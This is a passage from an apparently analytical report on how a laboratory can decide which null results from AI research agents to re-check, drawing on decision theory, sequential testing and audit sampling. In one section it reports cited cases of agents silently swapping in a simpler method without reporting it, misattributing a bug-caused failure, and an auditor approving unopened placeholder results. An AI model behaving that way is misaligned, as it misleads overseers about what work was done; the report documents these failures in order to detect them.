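The useful measure of a re-check is its conditional sensitivity, which is the chance that it finds a direction that works, given that the first test missed it. This is usually lower than its ordinary sensitivity, because the first test has already found most of the easy cases.

Suppose that of the 20 working directions in the invented programme, the agents have a 90% chance of recognising ten and a 30% chance of recognising the other ten. Their average sensitivity is still 60%. They would miss one of the easy directions and seven of the hard ones, on average. If the same agents tested those eight again, they would find 0.9 of the one and 2.1 of the seven, or three in total. The conditional sensitivity is therefore 38%. For a repeat by the same procedure,

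conditional sensitivity = s − V / (1 − s)

where s is the ordinary sensitivity and V is the variance, across working directions, in the chance of finding each one. If every direction is equally easy to find, V is zero and a repeat works as well as the first test. If the agents always find 12 of the directions and never find the other eight, the conditional sensitivity is zero.

Repeated attempts in ScienceIDE can be used to estimate this. Its hard set contains 85 tasks with a one-hour limit, and private checks compare the finished software's output with reference values. Every task has a known solution, so each failure means the model missed a solution that exists. Geng and colleagues report that, across the 14 models with at least three attempts at every task, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three valid attempts.

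Most failures persisted, which weakens the case for trying again. In a mixed set of three attempts, the chance that a randomly chosen attempt failed and another one succeeded is one in three, so about 9% of all pairs of attempts go from failure to success. The published success rates imply that between 56% and 87% of attempts failed. Dividing 9% by those figures gives a conditional sensitivity (the chance that another attempt succeeds after one fails) of only 11% to 17%.

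The gap is even larger for Astra, which succeeded in 63% of its attempts. Its results varied on only eight of the 85 tasks, which implies that a repeat would succeed after about 9% of its failures. Eight tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The tasks were also chosen partly because they were hard for a reference model, and they involved fixing code rather than judging research ideas. A laboratory's own repeats could succeed after a considerably larger share of failures.

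The logs help explain why the failures persisted. On one task, all three of Astra's attempts changed the same wrong logarithm. On another, both Astra and Fable 5.1 left out the same rule for keeping the previous time step. An agent's own tests can also miss such errors. On a third task, Astra's failed and successful attempts both passed tests that compared repeated runs of their own code, which showed only that each attempt gave consistent results.

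Switching models helps but doesn't remove the problem. In a sample with one attempt per model, Fable 5.1 solved 57 of the 85 tasks. Of the 28 it missed, a weaker model called Terra solved six (21%), and the 14 other models together solved 15 (54%). No model solved the remaining 13. A laboratory would find it harder to benefit from 14 extra answers than these figures suggest, because it wouldn't have ScienceIDE's private checks to identify the correct one.

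Conditional sensitivity also determines how much a second null should increase confidence in the first. If c is the conditional sensitivity, o is the false omission rate before the re-check, and the re-check never produces a false success, the chance that the direction works after a second null is

o(1 − c) / (1 − oc)

| Conditional sensitivity | Missed directions found, out of 8 | Chance that a direction works after a second null |
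|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 1.9% |
| 38% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| 9% | 0.7 | 4.3% |

That chance was 4.7% before the re-check, so a second null from a repeat with 9% conditional sensitivity is almost no evidence. Someone who used the agents' ordinary sensitivity of 60% would wrongly think that the second null had cut the chance by more than half.

A laboratory can measure conditional sensitivity with its seeded positives. If the agents miss eight of 20, it can apply each kind of re-check to those eight and count how many each kind catches. Catching three of the eight would give an estimate of 38%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 76%. Even this rough measurement could show that rebuilding the test catches several misses while extra runs catch none.

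### Separating code faults from design faults

A re-check costs less if the laboratory first works out what kind of fault to look for. Ma and colleagues automated this step in a procedure called Multi-Hypothesis Failure Attribution, which is part of SAGE. Many research agents write a single reflection on a failed experiment and act on the first explanation they think of. SAGE considers several:

1. If the experiment produced no measurements, SAGE treats this as a code fault and repairs the code.
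2. If there are measurements, a model proposes three to five explanations for the poor result. Each must cite evidence from the run and blame either the method or the experimental design. If they all blame the same one, the model tries again.
3. A separate model, prompted to be sceptical, checks each explanation, corrects its category if necessary and scores its severity from 0 to 1.
4. A fixed rule turns the most severe explanation into an action, such as accepting the result, revising the method, redesigning the experiment or abandoning the hypothesis.
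5. Another model judges whether the experiment gave a valid result. If it decides with at least 60% confidence that the result is valid, SAGE can't abandon the hypothesis and has to refine it instead.

The last step guards directly against false negatives by stopping SAGE from dropping an idea after a valid but weak result. It doesn't protect an idea whose experiment never worked. SAGE abandoned hypotheses on two of the 12 topics in its main test, both times after a run labeled a "phantom run" in its records. At least one of those runs had produced no usable data, so there was no evidence against the idea.

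SAGE also has no separate category for bugs that still produce numbers. In a forecasting project, it first repaired a program that hadn't run any experiment, then noticed implausibly large errors and traced them to a wrong denominator in the error measure. SAGE classed the wrong denominator as a fault in the method and corrected it, but someone reading only that label might count it against the idea.

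The 12 topics covered machine learning, statistics, quantum computing, biology and physics. SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 of them, compared with five for the same system with a single reflection. Infrastructure problems caused the simpler system's failures on two topics. Excluding those two, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the simpler system on five. A full SAGE project cost about $10 to $20 in model fees.

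Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure and had a language model score the resulting papers out of ten. The scores ranged from 5 to 8 for the full system, 5 to 7 without the sceptical model, 3 to 7 with only one explanation, and 0 to 6 with the whole procedure removed. These ranges may be unreliable, because each supposedly covers 12 papers, but in the main results the full system scored 4 on one topic, which is below its reported range, and has no paper on another.

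The tests show that SAGE more often gets an experiment to produce results, but not how often it corrects a false null result for an idea that works, because nobody knew which of its hypotheses were true. Testing it on seeded positives, which are hypotheses already known to be true, would measure that rate.

### What to attach to a null

The agent that ran the test can make a later re-check much cheaper, because it already has the code, the data and a working pipeline. Four attachments would cover most of what a checker needs. The entries below are invented, for a training method meant to make a model more honest:

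| Attachment | Example | How it helps the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Working control | A known honesty method raised the score by seven points in the same pipeline. | Makes a broken pipeline or evaluator unlikely |
| Measured noise | Runs vary by three points. Three runs on each side would detect a six-point gain four times out of five. | Shows whether more runs could change the result |
| Scope tested | One model with 2 billion parameters, one dataset, 30 minutes of training and three learning rates. | Prevents a narrow null from ruling out the whole direction |
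| Conditions for reopening | Retest if the training objective changes or the budget exceeds two hours. | Shows when the null may have gone out of date |

The control and the noise estimate are more convincing if the agent fixes its analysis in advance. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) used AI agents to write much of its code, but it tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before the script processed any real results. It also recorded each experiment's plan with a digital fingerprint, so that any later change would be detectable. One control can serve every direction that uses the same pipeline and evaluator, which limits the extra work in a programme of 200 directions.

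A negative control should have no effect, so any change it produces is a measure of noise. In one draft in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an agent reported a gain from adding numerical features to its model, but scrambled features and different random seeds produced changes just as large. After review, the agent withdrew its claim that the features had caused the gain. The same comparison can show that a test was too noisy to justify rejecting an idea. If scrambled inputs move the score by five points, the test could not have detected a gain of two.

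Existing report templates cover only part of this. Zimmer and colleagues require agents to record the goal, hypothesis, method, code changes, results, analysis and next steps of every experiment, including failures, and to grade each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* has its agents write down the hypothesis before they see results and give at least one alternative explanation. When agents report a null result with a likely alternative explanation, such as too little training, a checker has somewhere to start. Neither template has a field for a working control or for the conditions for reopening the question.

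The conditions for reopening a rejected idea matter most when software reads the record of failures. After SAGE abandons a hypothesis, it stores the failure and replaces any new idea that is too similar. A wrong rejection therefore also blocks variants that might have exposed the mistake. If the record included the tested settings and the reason for the failure, the software could block exact repeats but still let an agent try the idea with a working control or a longer training run.

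## Deciding whether to re-check a null and when to stop

Re-checking one null can cost from $55 to several thousand dollars, and some kinds of re-check catch far more mistakes than others. Whether a re-check is worth its price depends on what the laboratory would do with the result. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding instead of deciding now.

### What an answer is worth

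Raiffa and Schlaifer set out how to calculate this value in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard took the idea further in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. The value is how much better the decision maker could expect to do by learning something first than by making the choice that looks best now.

Raiffa and Schlaifer begin with perfect information, an imaginary experiment that always reveals the truth. Suppose a laboratory has a null with a 4.7% chance of being wrong, the average in the invented programme, and would otherwise drop the direction. If the direction doesn't work, perfect information changes nothing. If it does work, the laboratory pursues it and gains a technique worth $410,000 by the earlier middle estimate, or $390,000 after subtracting $20,000 for follow-up. Perfect information about this null is therefore worth 4.7% of $390,000, or about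 $18,400, and no real re-check can be worth more.

A real re-check is worth less than a perfect one because it misses some working directions and passes some that don't work. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the value of such imperfect evidence the expected value of sample information. The net gain is this value minus the cost of the re-check, which is worth running only if the net gain is positive.

Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing. If a laboratory has no staff to follow up a revived direction this year, it will drop the direction whatever the re-check finds, so it shouldn't spend the $2,000 on re-checking. *Rounding up the usual suspects*, an article on epidemiology, similarly argues that a study has high value only if it is likely to change decisions with large consequences. *Don't Look Now*, by the philosophers Ahmed and Salow, goes further and disputes the standard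 theorem that free, reliable information is always worth having before a decision. It argues that seeking information is rational only when doing so makes the choice depend on the answer.

Further research can be valuable even after a disappointing result. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* assesses ways to keep participants from leaving clinical trials, including rewriting the information leaflets after testing them on readers. Two randomised studies suggested that rewriting slightly reduces retention, with an expected loss of 20 participants in every 1,000, so the best choice for now is to leave the leaflets alone. But there is a 33% chance that rewriting helps, and the guidance estimates the value of further research at about 11 participants per 1,000, nearly three times the median for the retention strategies it covers.

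### A rule for one re-check

The same reasoning gives a rule for nulls. As before, let o be the chance that the null is a false negative, and c the conditional sensitivity of the re-check. Let V be the technique's value minus the cost of follow-up, and K the cost of the re-check. The re-check can also revive a dud, a direction that doesn't work. Let f be the chance that it revives a given dud, and D the resulting cost.

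With probability o × c, the direction works and the re-check finds it, so the laboratory gains V. With probability (1 − o) × f, the direction is a dud and the re-check revives it, so the laboratory loses D. In every other case the direction stays dropped and the laboratory has lost only the price of the check. The re-check is worth buying when

o × c × V > K + (1 − o) × f × D

Suppose the re-check costs $2,000, catches 80% of the working directions that the first test missed, and revives 5% of duds. Suppose also that each revived dud costs $50,000, made up of $20,000 for follow-up and a 5% chance that the dud survives it and does $600,000 of harm. The right-hand side is then $2,000 plus about $2,400 for revived duds, or about $4,400. The left-hand side is 3.8% of V, so the technique must be worth at least about $116,000 to justify the re-check.

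If the conditional sensitivity is only 20%, the technique must be worth about $466,000 for a re-check to break even. A technique worth $390,000 is therefore worth re-checking only if the check is sensitive enough. The laboratory can expect to gain $10,300 after all costs if the sensitivity is 80%, but to lose about $700 if it is 20%.

Revived duds account for more than half of the $116,000. Even if the re-check were free, a technique would have to be worth $63,000 to justify it, so a laboratory may gain more from a stricter re-check than from a cheaper one. The re-check starts with about 20 duds for every working direction, so a revived direction has only a 44% chance of working. That is enough to justify follow-up but not relying on the technique.

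### When to stop

If the re-check also finds nothing, the chance that the direction works falls to

o(1 − c) / [o(1 − c) + (1 − o)(1 − f)]

With the assumed figures, that is about 1.0%. A further check on the same terms then has to meet a much higher standard, and each failure raises it again:

| Failed re-checks so far | Chance that the direction works | Value needed for another re-check |
|---|---|---|
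| None | 4.7% | $116,000 |
| One | 1.0% | $544,000 |
| Two | 0.2% | $2.6 million |
| Three | 0.05% | $12 million |

At $390,000, the rule justifies only one re-check. The table's figures also favor further checks, because they assume that each one catches 80% of the working directions that all earlier ones missed. If the second re-check caught only 20% of them, it would be justified only for a technique worth at least about $2.2 million.

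Statisticians first solved a problem of this kind during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method was to fix the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, and call one design better if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

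Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published a method that decides after every observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or continue. It tracks how probable the results so far would be if one hypothesis were true, divided by how probable they would be if the other were true. The test stops when this ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. If α and β are the error rates that the tester will tolerate, the limits are approximately

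upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test between two such hypotheses achieves the same error rates with fewer observations on average.

A laboratory could apply Wald's test to its re-checks. Suppose it tolerates a 5% chance of reviving a direction that doesn't work and a 10% chance of dropping one that does. It would then revive a direction once the likelihood ratio reached 18 and drop it once the ratio fell to 0.105. Under the assumptions above, a successful re-check multiplies the ratio by 16 (80% divided by 5%), and a failed one multiplies it by 0.21 (20% divided by 95%). The laboratory would therefore need two failures in a row to drop the direction, whether it was worth $50,000 or $50 million, because the limits depend only on the error rates.

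Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a separate lecture with the same title, describes a version that does take account of value. It assigns a loss to each kind of error and a cost to each observation, and it continues only while another observation is expected to save more than it costs. For nulls, this produces two limits on the chance that a direction works:

drop the direction below (K + fD) / (cV + fD)

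start the follow-up above [(1 − f)D − K] / [(1 − c)V + (1 − f)D]

For a technique worth $390,000, these limits are 1.4% and 36%. A null with a 4.7% chance of being wrong lies between them, so the laboratory re-checks it. If the technique fails again, the chance falls to 1.0% and the laboratory drops the direction. If it works this time, the chance rises to 44% and the laboratory begins the follow-up.

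These limits account for only the next check, which can make a laboratory stop too early. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in clinical trials. Each time researchers analyse the data so far, they compare the expected gain from continuing to the next analysis with the cost of reaching it. This gain is a lower bound on the value of continuing, because the trial could also go on past the next analysis. The value of perfect information is an upper bound, so if it wouldn't justify the cost, the trial can stop without further calculation. Looking several analyses ahead takes far more computing, and Dymock and colleagues recommend considering it only when the two bounds lead to different decisions.

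A $2,000 re-check of a null cannot be worth its cost if the technique is worth less than $42,500, because even perfect information would then be worth less than $2,000. Above $116,000, a single re-check is worth its cost. Between these values, the laboratory could plan to confirm any success with a second $2,000 check before it starts the expensive follow-up. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the required value falls from $116,000 to about $76,000.

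The same option lowers the value needed to justify a further check after one failure from $544,000 to about $340,000. At $390,000, another check would be worth running, but its expected gain would be only about $330. It would lose money if it caught 60% of the remaining working directions instead of 80%. Repeated attempts often fail in the same way, so stopping after one good re-check is reasonable for a technique of this value.

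### Why a significance threshold should not decide

Agents usually report a null because a result missed a threshold for statistical significance. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued against using such thresholds to choose between medical treatments. He proposed adopting the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. Uncertainty matters for the separate decision of whether to pay for more research. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* adds that a statistically insignificant difference in a sample can't rule out a large difference in the population.

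Two nulls from the same test can deserve very different treatment. In the earlier example, a safety benchmark has three points of noise between runs, and the new method and the baseline get three runs each. At the usual 5% level, the new method must score about four points higher than the baseline to count as a success. Suppose a working method truly gains six points, one that doesn't work gains nothing, 10% of methods work, and noise is the only source of error.

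| Observed gain | Agent's report | Chance that the method works | Value needed for a re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Null | 10% | $53,000 |
| 0 points | Null | 0.6% | $1.0 million |

A three-point gain is exactly halfway between the average gains from an ineffective method and a working one, so the chance that the method works stays at the original 10%. A gain of zero is strong evidence against the method and makes that chance 18 times smaller. An agent that writes "no significant improvement" in both cases hides this difference, so a laboratory that wants to apply the rule needs the measured gain and its uncertainty as well as the verdict.

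Insisting on statistical significance can also take too much data and time. *Decision curve analysis*, an article on evaluating medical prediction models, estimates that requiring a statistically significant net benefit could take samples in the millions, and warns that the delay would harm patients. Similarly, Dymock and colleagues argue that a trial funders dismiss as too small may still be worth more than it costs.

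Claxton's argument is weaker when a choice is hard to undo. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* explains that if approving a treatment incurs unrecoverable costs, it may be better to withhold approval until more data arrive. Starting a follow-up on a null commits a laboratory to little, so the expected net benefit is a good guide to whether to start one. Releasing a model because a technique appears to make it safe is much harder to reverse. The rule can still cover that case if the loss from a dud includes the harm from a mistaken release.

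### Very large values

Someone who thinks that a missed technique could have prevented a catastrophe might value it at $1 billion. Even at that value, re-checking a null would stop under the rule after six failures, because each failure multiplies the value required to justify another check by almost five.

Raiffa and Schlaifer give a tighter limit by showing that it never pays to spend more on information than the expected loss from the best choice available now. For a technique worth $1 billion, the best choice is to send the direction straight to follow-up rather than drop it. The expected loss from doing that is the 95.3% chance of a dud times $50,000, or about $47,600. The laboratory should therefore never plan to spend more than $47,600 on checking this null, however valuable the technique might be. With the assumed figures, immediate follow-up beats a $2,000 re-check once the technique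 is worth more than about $4.6 million.

The harm from reviving a dud is also likely to grow with the value of the technique. If a laboratory would rely on a technique to release a dangerous model, a false belief that it works could cause enormous harm. When the harm and the value are both very large, the resources used by the re-check hardly matter, and the decision depends on the ratio of harm to value. With the assumed accuracy, even a re-check that used no resources wouldn't be worthwhile if the harm from reviving a dud exceeded about 79% of the value of a working technique.

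These limits don't fully answer the objection. If every technique were worth $1 billion and each dud cost only $50,000, the laboratory should follow up all 170 nulls. It would spend about $8.1 million on the 162 duds and recover eight techniques. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute the assumed values. People who apply a worst-case figure to every direction usually leave out the chance that another technique could do the same job.

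### Guessed inputs

Nobody knows the inputs precisely, and a formula can make guesses look more reliable than they are. But Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that decisions made without explicit numbers are more arbitrary, because they usually fall back on convention. They complain that statisticians treat the 5% and 95% levels with "superstitious awe". Leaving out the numbers still involves a judgement, since a laboratory that never buys the re-check described above is acting as if no technique it has dropped is worth more than $116,000.

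Raiffa and Schlaifer also advise decision makers to pick out the reasonable options by intuition first, then calculate only where it seems worth the effort. The inputs can be in any common unit, such as dollars, patients cured or hours of research. At $150 an hour, $116,000 is about 780 hours of a researcher's time. A research manager may find it easier to say whether a technique is worth 19 weeks of one person's work than to give it a price.

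The next table varies one assumption at a time and shows how the required value changes. The range for the first input comes from assuming that 2% to 30% of the screened directions work, and the price range covers the re-checks costed earlier.

| Input | Range | Value needed for a re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the null is wrong | 0.9% to 16% | $620,000 down to $32,000 |
| Conditional sensitivity | 20% to 90% | $466,000 down to $103,000 |
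| Price of the re-check | $55 to $3,745 | $65,000 up to $163,000 |
| Chance of reviving a dud | 1% to 15% | $66,000 up to $243,000 |
| Cost of a revived dud | $20,000 to $200,000 | $78,000 up to $306,000 |

The chance that the null is wrong has the largest effect here, changing the required value about 19-fold, and the price of the re-check has the smallest. But the value of the technique is far more uncertain than any of these inputs, with earlier low and high estimates of $12,000 and $12 million, so it most often determines the answer. A rough guess is enough at either extreme, because at the low estimate the technique wouldn't repay its own follow-up, and at the high estimate the laboratory should skip the re-check and start the follow-up.

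A table like this doesn't show which input is worth measuring better, but *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes a measure that does. The expected value of partial perfect information is the most a decision maker could expect to gain from further research on one input. Suppose the laboratory thinks its conditional sensitivity is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, and the technique is worth $390,000. Without knowing more, it should buy the re-check, because the possible gain of $10,300 far outweighs the possible loss of about $700. Learning the true sensitivity first would avoid that loss half the time, so it would be worth about $360 for this null. But one measurement with seeded positives could inform decisions about all 170 nulls. If each missed technique were worth $390,000, the measurement could be worth up to about $60,000.

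### Testing something new instead

A re-check with a positive net gain may still not be the best use of the money. *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation* points out that money spent on research always has an opportunity cost, the benefit it could have produced elsewhere. For a laboratory that screens safety techniques, the obvious alternative is to test another direction.

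Suppose that screening a new direction in the invented programme also costs $2,000, with the same 10% base rate, 60% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate as before. The screen has a 6% chance of finding a technique worth $390,000 and a 9% chance of producing a false success that costs $50,000. The expected gain after costs is $16,900, compared with $10,300 for re-checking an average null, so if the laboratory can afford only one, it should test the new direction.

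This result depends on a supply of equally good ideas. If fewer than about 7% of the new directions would work, the re-check is the better choice. A laboratory that screens its most promising ideas first will probably reach that point eventually, since DeepScientist's randomly chosen ideas did worse than its selected ones.

A lower price can also reverse the comparison, since a re-check can often reuse code and data from the first test. If a re-check cost $500 and remained as accurate, the laboratory could re-check four nulls for the price of one new test. The total expected gain would be about $47,000 if the missed techniques aren't substitutes for one another. The rule should therefore count the value of the best alternative use of the money as part of the cost of every re-check, and that cost will change as the laboratory uses up its good ideas.

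## Choosing which nulls to audit on a fixed budget

Re-checking all 170 nulls in the invented programme at $2,000 each would cost $340,000. A laboratory with less money has to audit, or re-check only a chosen subset. It needs a way to compare nulls and a way to learn something about the ones it does not re-check.

### Ranking nulls by expected gain per dollar

The rule for a single null compares the expected gain from a re-check with its price. To rank many nulls, the laboratory divides one by the other:

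gain per dollar = (chance that the null is wrong × conditional sensitivity × value of the technique) / price of the re-check

It then works down the list until the money runs out. The next table applies this to three nulls with assumed figures. The conditional sensitivity is 80% for all three, and the calculation leaves out the cost of reviving directions that don't work.

| Null | Chance that it is wrong | Value of the technique | Price of the re-check | Expected gain | Gain per dollar |
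|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $5 million | $2,000 | $80,000 | 40 |
| B | 5% | $500,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | 10 |
| C | 15% | $100,000 | $500 | $12,000 | 24 |

The right order is A, C, B. Starting with the least trustworthy null would give C, B, A. A budget of $2,500 would then go to checking C and B, for an expected gain of $32,000, whereas spending it on A and C would bring an expected $92,000. Including the earlier assumed cost of revived duds lowers the figures for A, B and C to about 39, 9 and 20, which leaves the order unchanged.

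Psychologists have worked out a similar rule for choosing which published findings to replicate. In *Deciding what to replicate*, Isager, Van Aert and colleagues (2020) multiply the value of being certain about a claim by the current uncertainty about it, then consider how much each replication would gain per dollar. Of 68 replication reports that explained their choice of study, 52 mentioned value and 51 uncertainty, but only four mentioned cost or feasibility. Cost matters in the example above, where C comes ahead of B only because its re-check is cheap.

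Isager and colleagues leave the quality of the replication out of their basic score because they assume it is unrelated to the score. Doing the same for nulls would be risky. One kind of re-check may catch several times as many errors as another, so the laboratory should choose the re-check and the null together.

A rough scoring grid may be enough when the inputs are guesses. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that develop ideas, run experiments and write papers. The system's reviewing agents tended to discard unlikely ideas with a large potential benefit, so Sun and colleagues had them judge likelihood and impact separately and look up a score from 1 to 9. If A counts as low likelihood and exceptional impact, B as medium on both, and C as high likelihood and low impact, the grid gives them 6, 5 and 4, which matches their order by expected gain before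 cost. But a nine-point scale can't capture thousandfold differences in value, so a laboratory should still estimate the value of any technique that might be exceptional.

The ranking is only as accurate as those estimates. A would drop below C if its technique were worth less than $3 million, and nobody can value an untested technique that precisely, so small differences in rank mean little. The ranking can also leave money unspent when the budget covers only a few checks. With $4,000, the laboratory would check A and C and have $1,500 left, which is too little for B. Checking A and B instead would gain $8,000 more. When the budget covers dozens of cheap checks, the leftover is too small to matter.

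### Signs that a null needs another look

A laboratory can't calculate a separate chance of error for each null from first principles, but it can look for signs that the test was weak. These six are visible in an agent's logs or in the record of other tests:

| Warning sign | Why the null may be wrong | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A crash or missing results | The agent may never have tested the idea | Repair the code and run it |
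| Only one run | Noise can hide a modest gain | Add runs |
| No working control | The pipeline may be unable to show any gain | Run a known success through it |
| A broad conclusion from a narrow test | The idea may work in settings the agent never tried | Narrow the recorded claim, then try another setting |
| Disagreement between agents | At least one of them is wrong | Compare their code and settings |
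| A changed setting since the test | The null may be out of date, as happened in Prime Intellect's speedrun | Repeat the test in the new setting |

Most of these signs raise the chance of error less than they seem to. Even after a crash, which makes the test uninformative, the null has only a 10% chance of being wrong, about twice the average in the invented programme. However, a repeat with working code has the agents' full 60% sensitivity, instead of the 38% assumed earlier for repeating a sound test. This is because a sound test would already have caught many of the working ideas that are easy to detect, leaving harder cases for the repeat.

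Disagreement between agents can further raise the chance that a direction works, because one of them has reported a success. Under the assumed figures, that chance is 23% if two agents test the same direction, make independent errors and reach opposite conclusions. Agreement is less informative if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. *VStress* (2026), which studies repeated automated checks, concludes that another checker helps only if it adds information the others lack.

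An agent's explanation for a failure is a poor reason to give a null lower priority for auditing. In one case from AGON, a bug inverted the reward in a search algorithm, so the search kept expanding the worst option. When asked about the poor results, the system attributed them to a feature of the search rule and never inspected the rewards. Sun and colleagues also found that coding agents replaced a method that ran too slowly with a simpler one without reporting the change. A null reported for the planned method would then be a result about the simpler one.

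The laboratory should therefore collect the signs from the code and output files rather than from the agent's summary. A case study in the same paper, written by AGON itself, describes an automated auditor that approved a project after counting its folders and files. More than 30 of the results files contained only placeholders, and the auditor had not opened any of them.

Sun and colleagues report their own experience and don't measure how often these failures occur. They are also inconsistent about whether an automated system can notice an agent giving up after one negative result. They class this failure as visible in one table and invisible in another. Counting runs would at least expose the clearest cases.

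Suppose that 40 of the 170 nulls came from worthless tests and show warning signs. At the 10% base rate, four of those 40 are wrong. The other four false negatives are among the 130 nulls without warning signs, an error rate of 3.1%. Auditing only the suspicious nulls would therefore miss half of the errors, even if every re-check were correct.

### Why some audits must be random

A laboratory that checks only its successes and its suspicious nulls can't estimate how many working directions it has missed. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to have the definitive examination for the disease.

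Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of a cancer scan in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

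Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. It applies the rate found in each group to everyone in that group:

1. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan have it.
2. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so about 50 of the 400 patients with a normal scan have it.
3. The scan therefore detected 67 of about 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

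This mistake was once common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites Greenes and Begg, who reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

The correction works only if nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A laboratory that audits only suspicious nulls breaks this condition. Suppose it confirms 12 of its 30 successes, thoroughly re-checks ten of its 40 suspicious nulls and finds one false negative. If it counts only the directions it has checked, it will conclude that its agents found 12 of 13 working directions, a sensitivity of 92%. If it applies the 10% error rate to all 170 nulls, it will conclude that they missed 17, a sensitivity of 41%. The true sensitivity in this example is 60%, but the laboratory can't estimate it from these audits because it has checked none of the other 130 nulls.

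Cronin and Vickers suggest giving the definitive examination to a random sample of the people who test negative. They warn that the sample must be large enough to include several missed cases. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. One published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

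Random audits of nulls have the same weakness when they find few errors. But they test the laboratory's real nulls, so unlike seeded positives, they don't depend on whether known techniques resemble undiscovered ones.

### How lawyers sample discarded documents

Lawyers face a similar problem when they must hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit. They use search terms or software to find the documents, and the other side wants to know how many they missed. An elusion test checks this with a random sample of the "null set", which the law firm Sidley describes as the documents that matched no search term, plus any matches that reviewers judged irrelevant. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the elusion rate, which corresponds to the false omission rate of an agent's nulls.

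In a patent dispute over portable cooling fans, the null set contained 590,706 documents. According to the decision published by FindLaw, one side sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant. That rate implies about 490 missed documents in the whole set, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,800. When errors are this rare, even a sample of thousands gives only a rough estimate of their number.

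That sample size was deliberate. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and lawyers have an "odd fixation" on the number. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that a judge in another case rejected the argument that sampling the null set would be too expensive. A lawyer can usually tell within minutes whether a document is relevant, but re-checking 2,400 of an agent's null results at $2,000 each would cost $4.8 million, and some of those re-checks would still miss the error.

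ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make a legal document search look more complete than it was, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. The same applies to nulls. Even if the laboratory in the invented programme knew that it had exactly eight false negatives, assuming that all 30 reported successes were real would give it a sensitivity of 30 out of 38, or 79%, which would be too high if any of those successes were false.

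The other warning is about repeated testing. Some legal teams keep searching and drawing new samples until one contains no relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that this makes them more likely to stop on a sample that missed the remaining relevant documents by chance. With eight false negatives among 170 nulls, a random sample of 30 has a 20% chance of containing none. A laboratory that drew three separate samples from the same 170 nulls would get at least one sample with no false negatives about half the time, even if it had corrected nothing. It should therefore decide in advance how many random audits to run and report the results of all of them.

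### How many random audits are enough

Suppose the laboratory audits 30 nulls at random and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be close to 10%. If a share p of the nulls is wrong and the audit never misses an error, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses for side effects that no patient in a small trial has had:

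upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 audits, the limit is 9.5%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides three by the number of audits and gives 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in the trials.

Both formulas treat the sample as a tiny part of the whole group, but the laboratory audited 30 of the 170 nulls, a substantial share. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of 14 false negatives, or 8.2% of all the nulls. All 14 would be among the 140 nulls that the laboratory didn't audit, so up to 10% of those could be false negatives.

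An audit that misses some errors proves less. If it catches a share c of them, the upper limit is the earlier one divided by c:

| Random audits with no errors found | Audit catches every error | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 68% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 12% | 25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 13% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% |

These limits are for a long series of nulls, and they would be somewhat lower for a sample from exactly 170. If repeats by the same agents catch 38% of errors, as assumed earlier, 30 of them could find nothing even when a quarter of the nulls were wrong. The laboratory should therefore use the most sensitive re-check its budget allows for random audits, even if that means doing fewer. Thirty audits that catch 80% of errors set a slightly lower limit than 60 that catch 38%.

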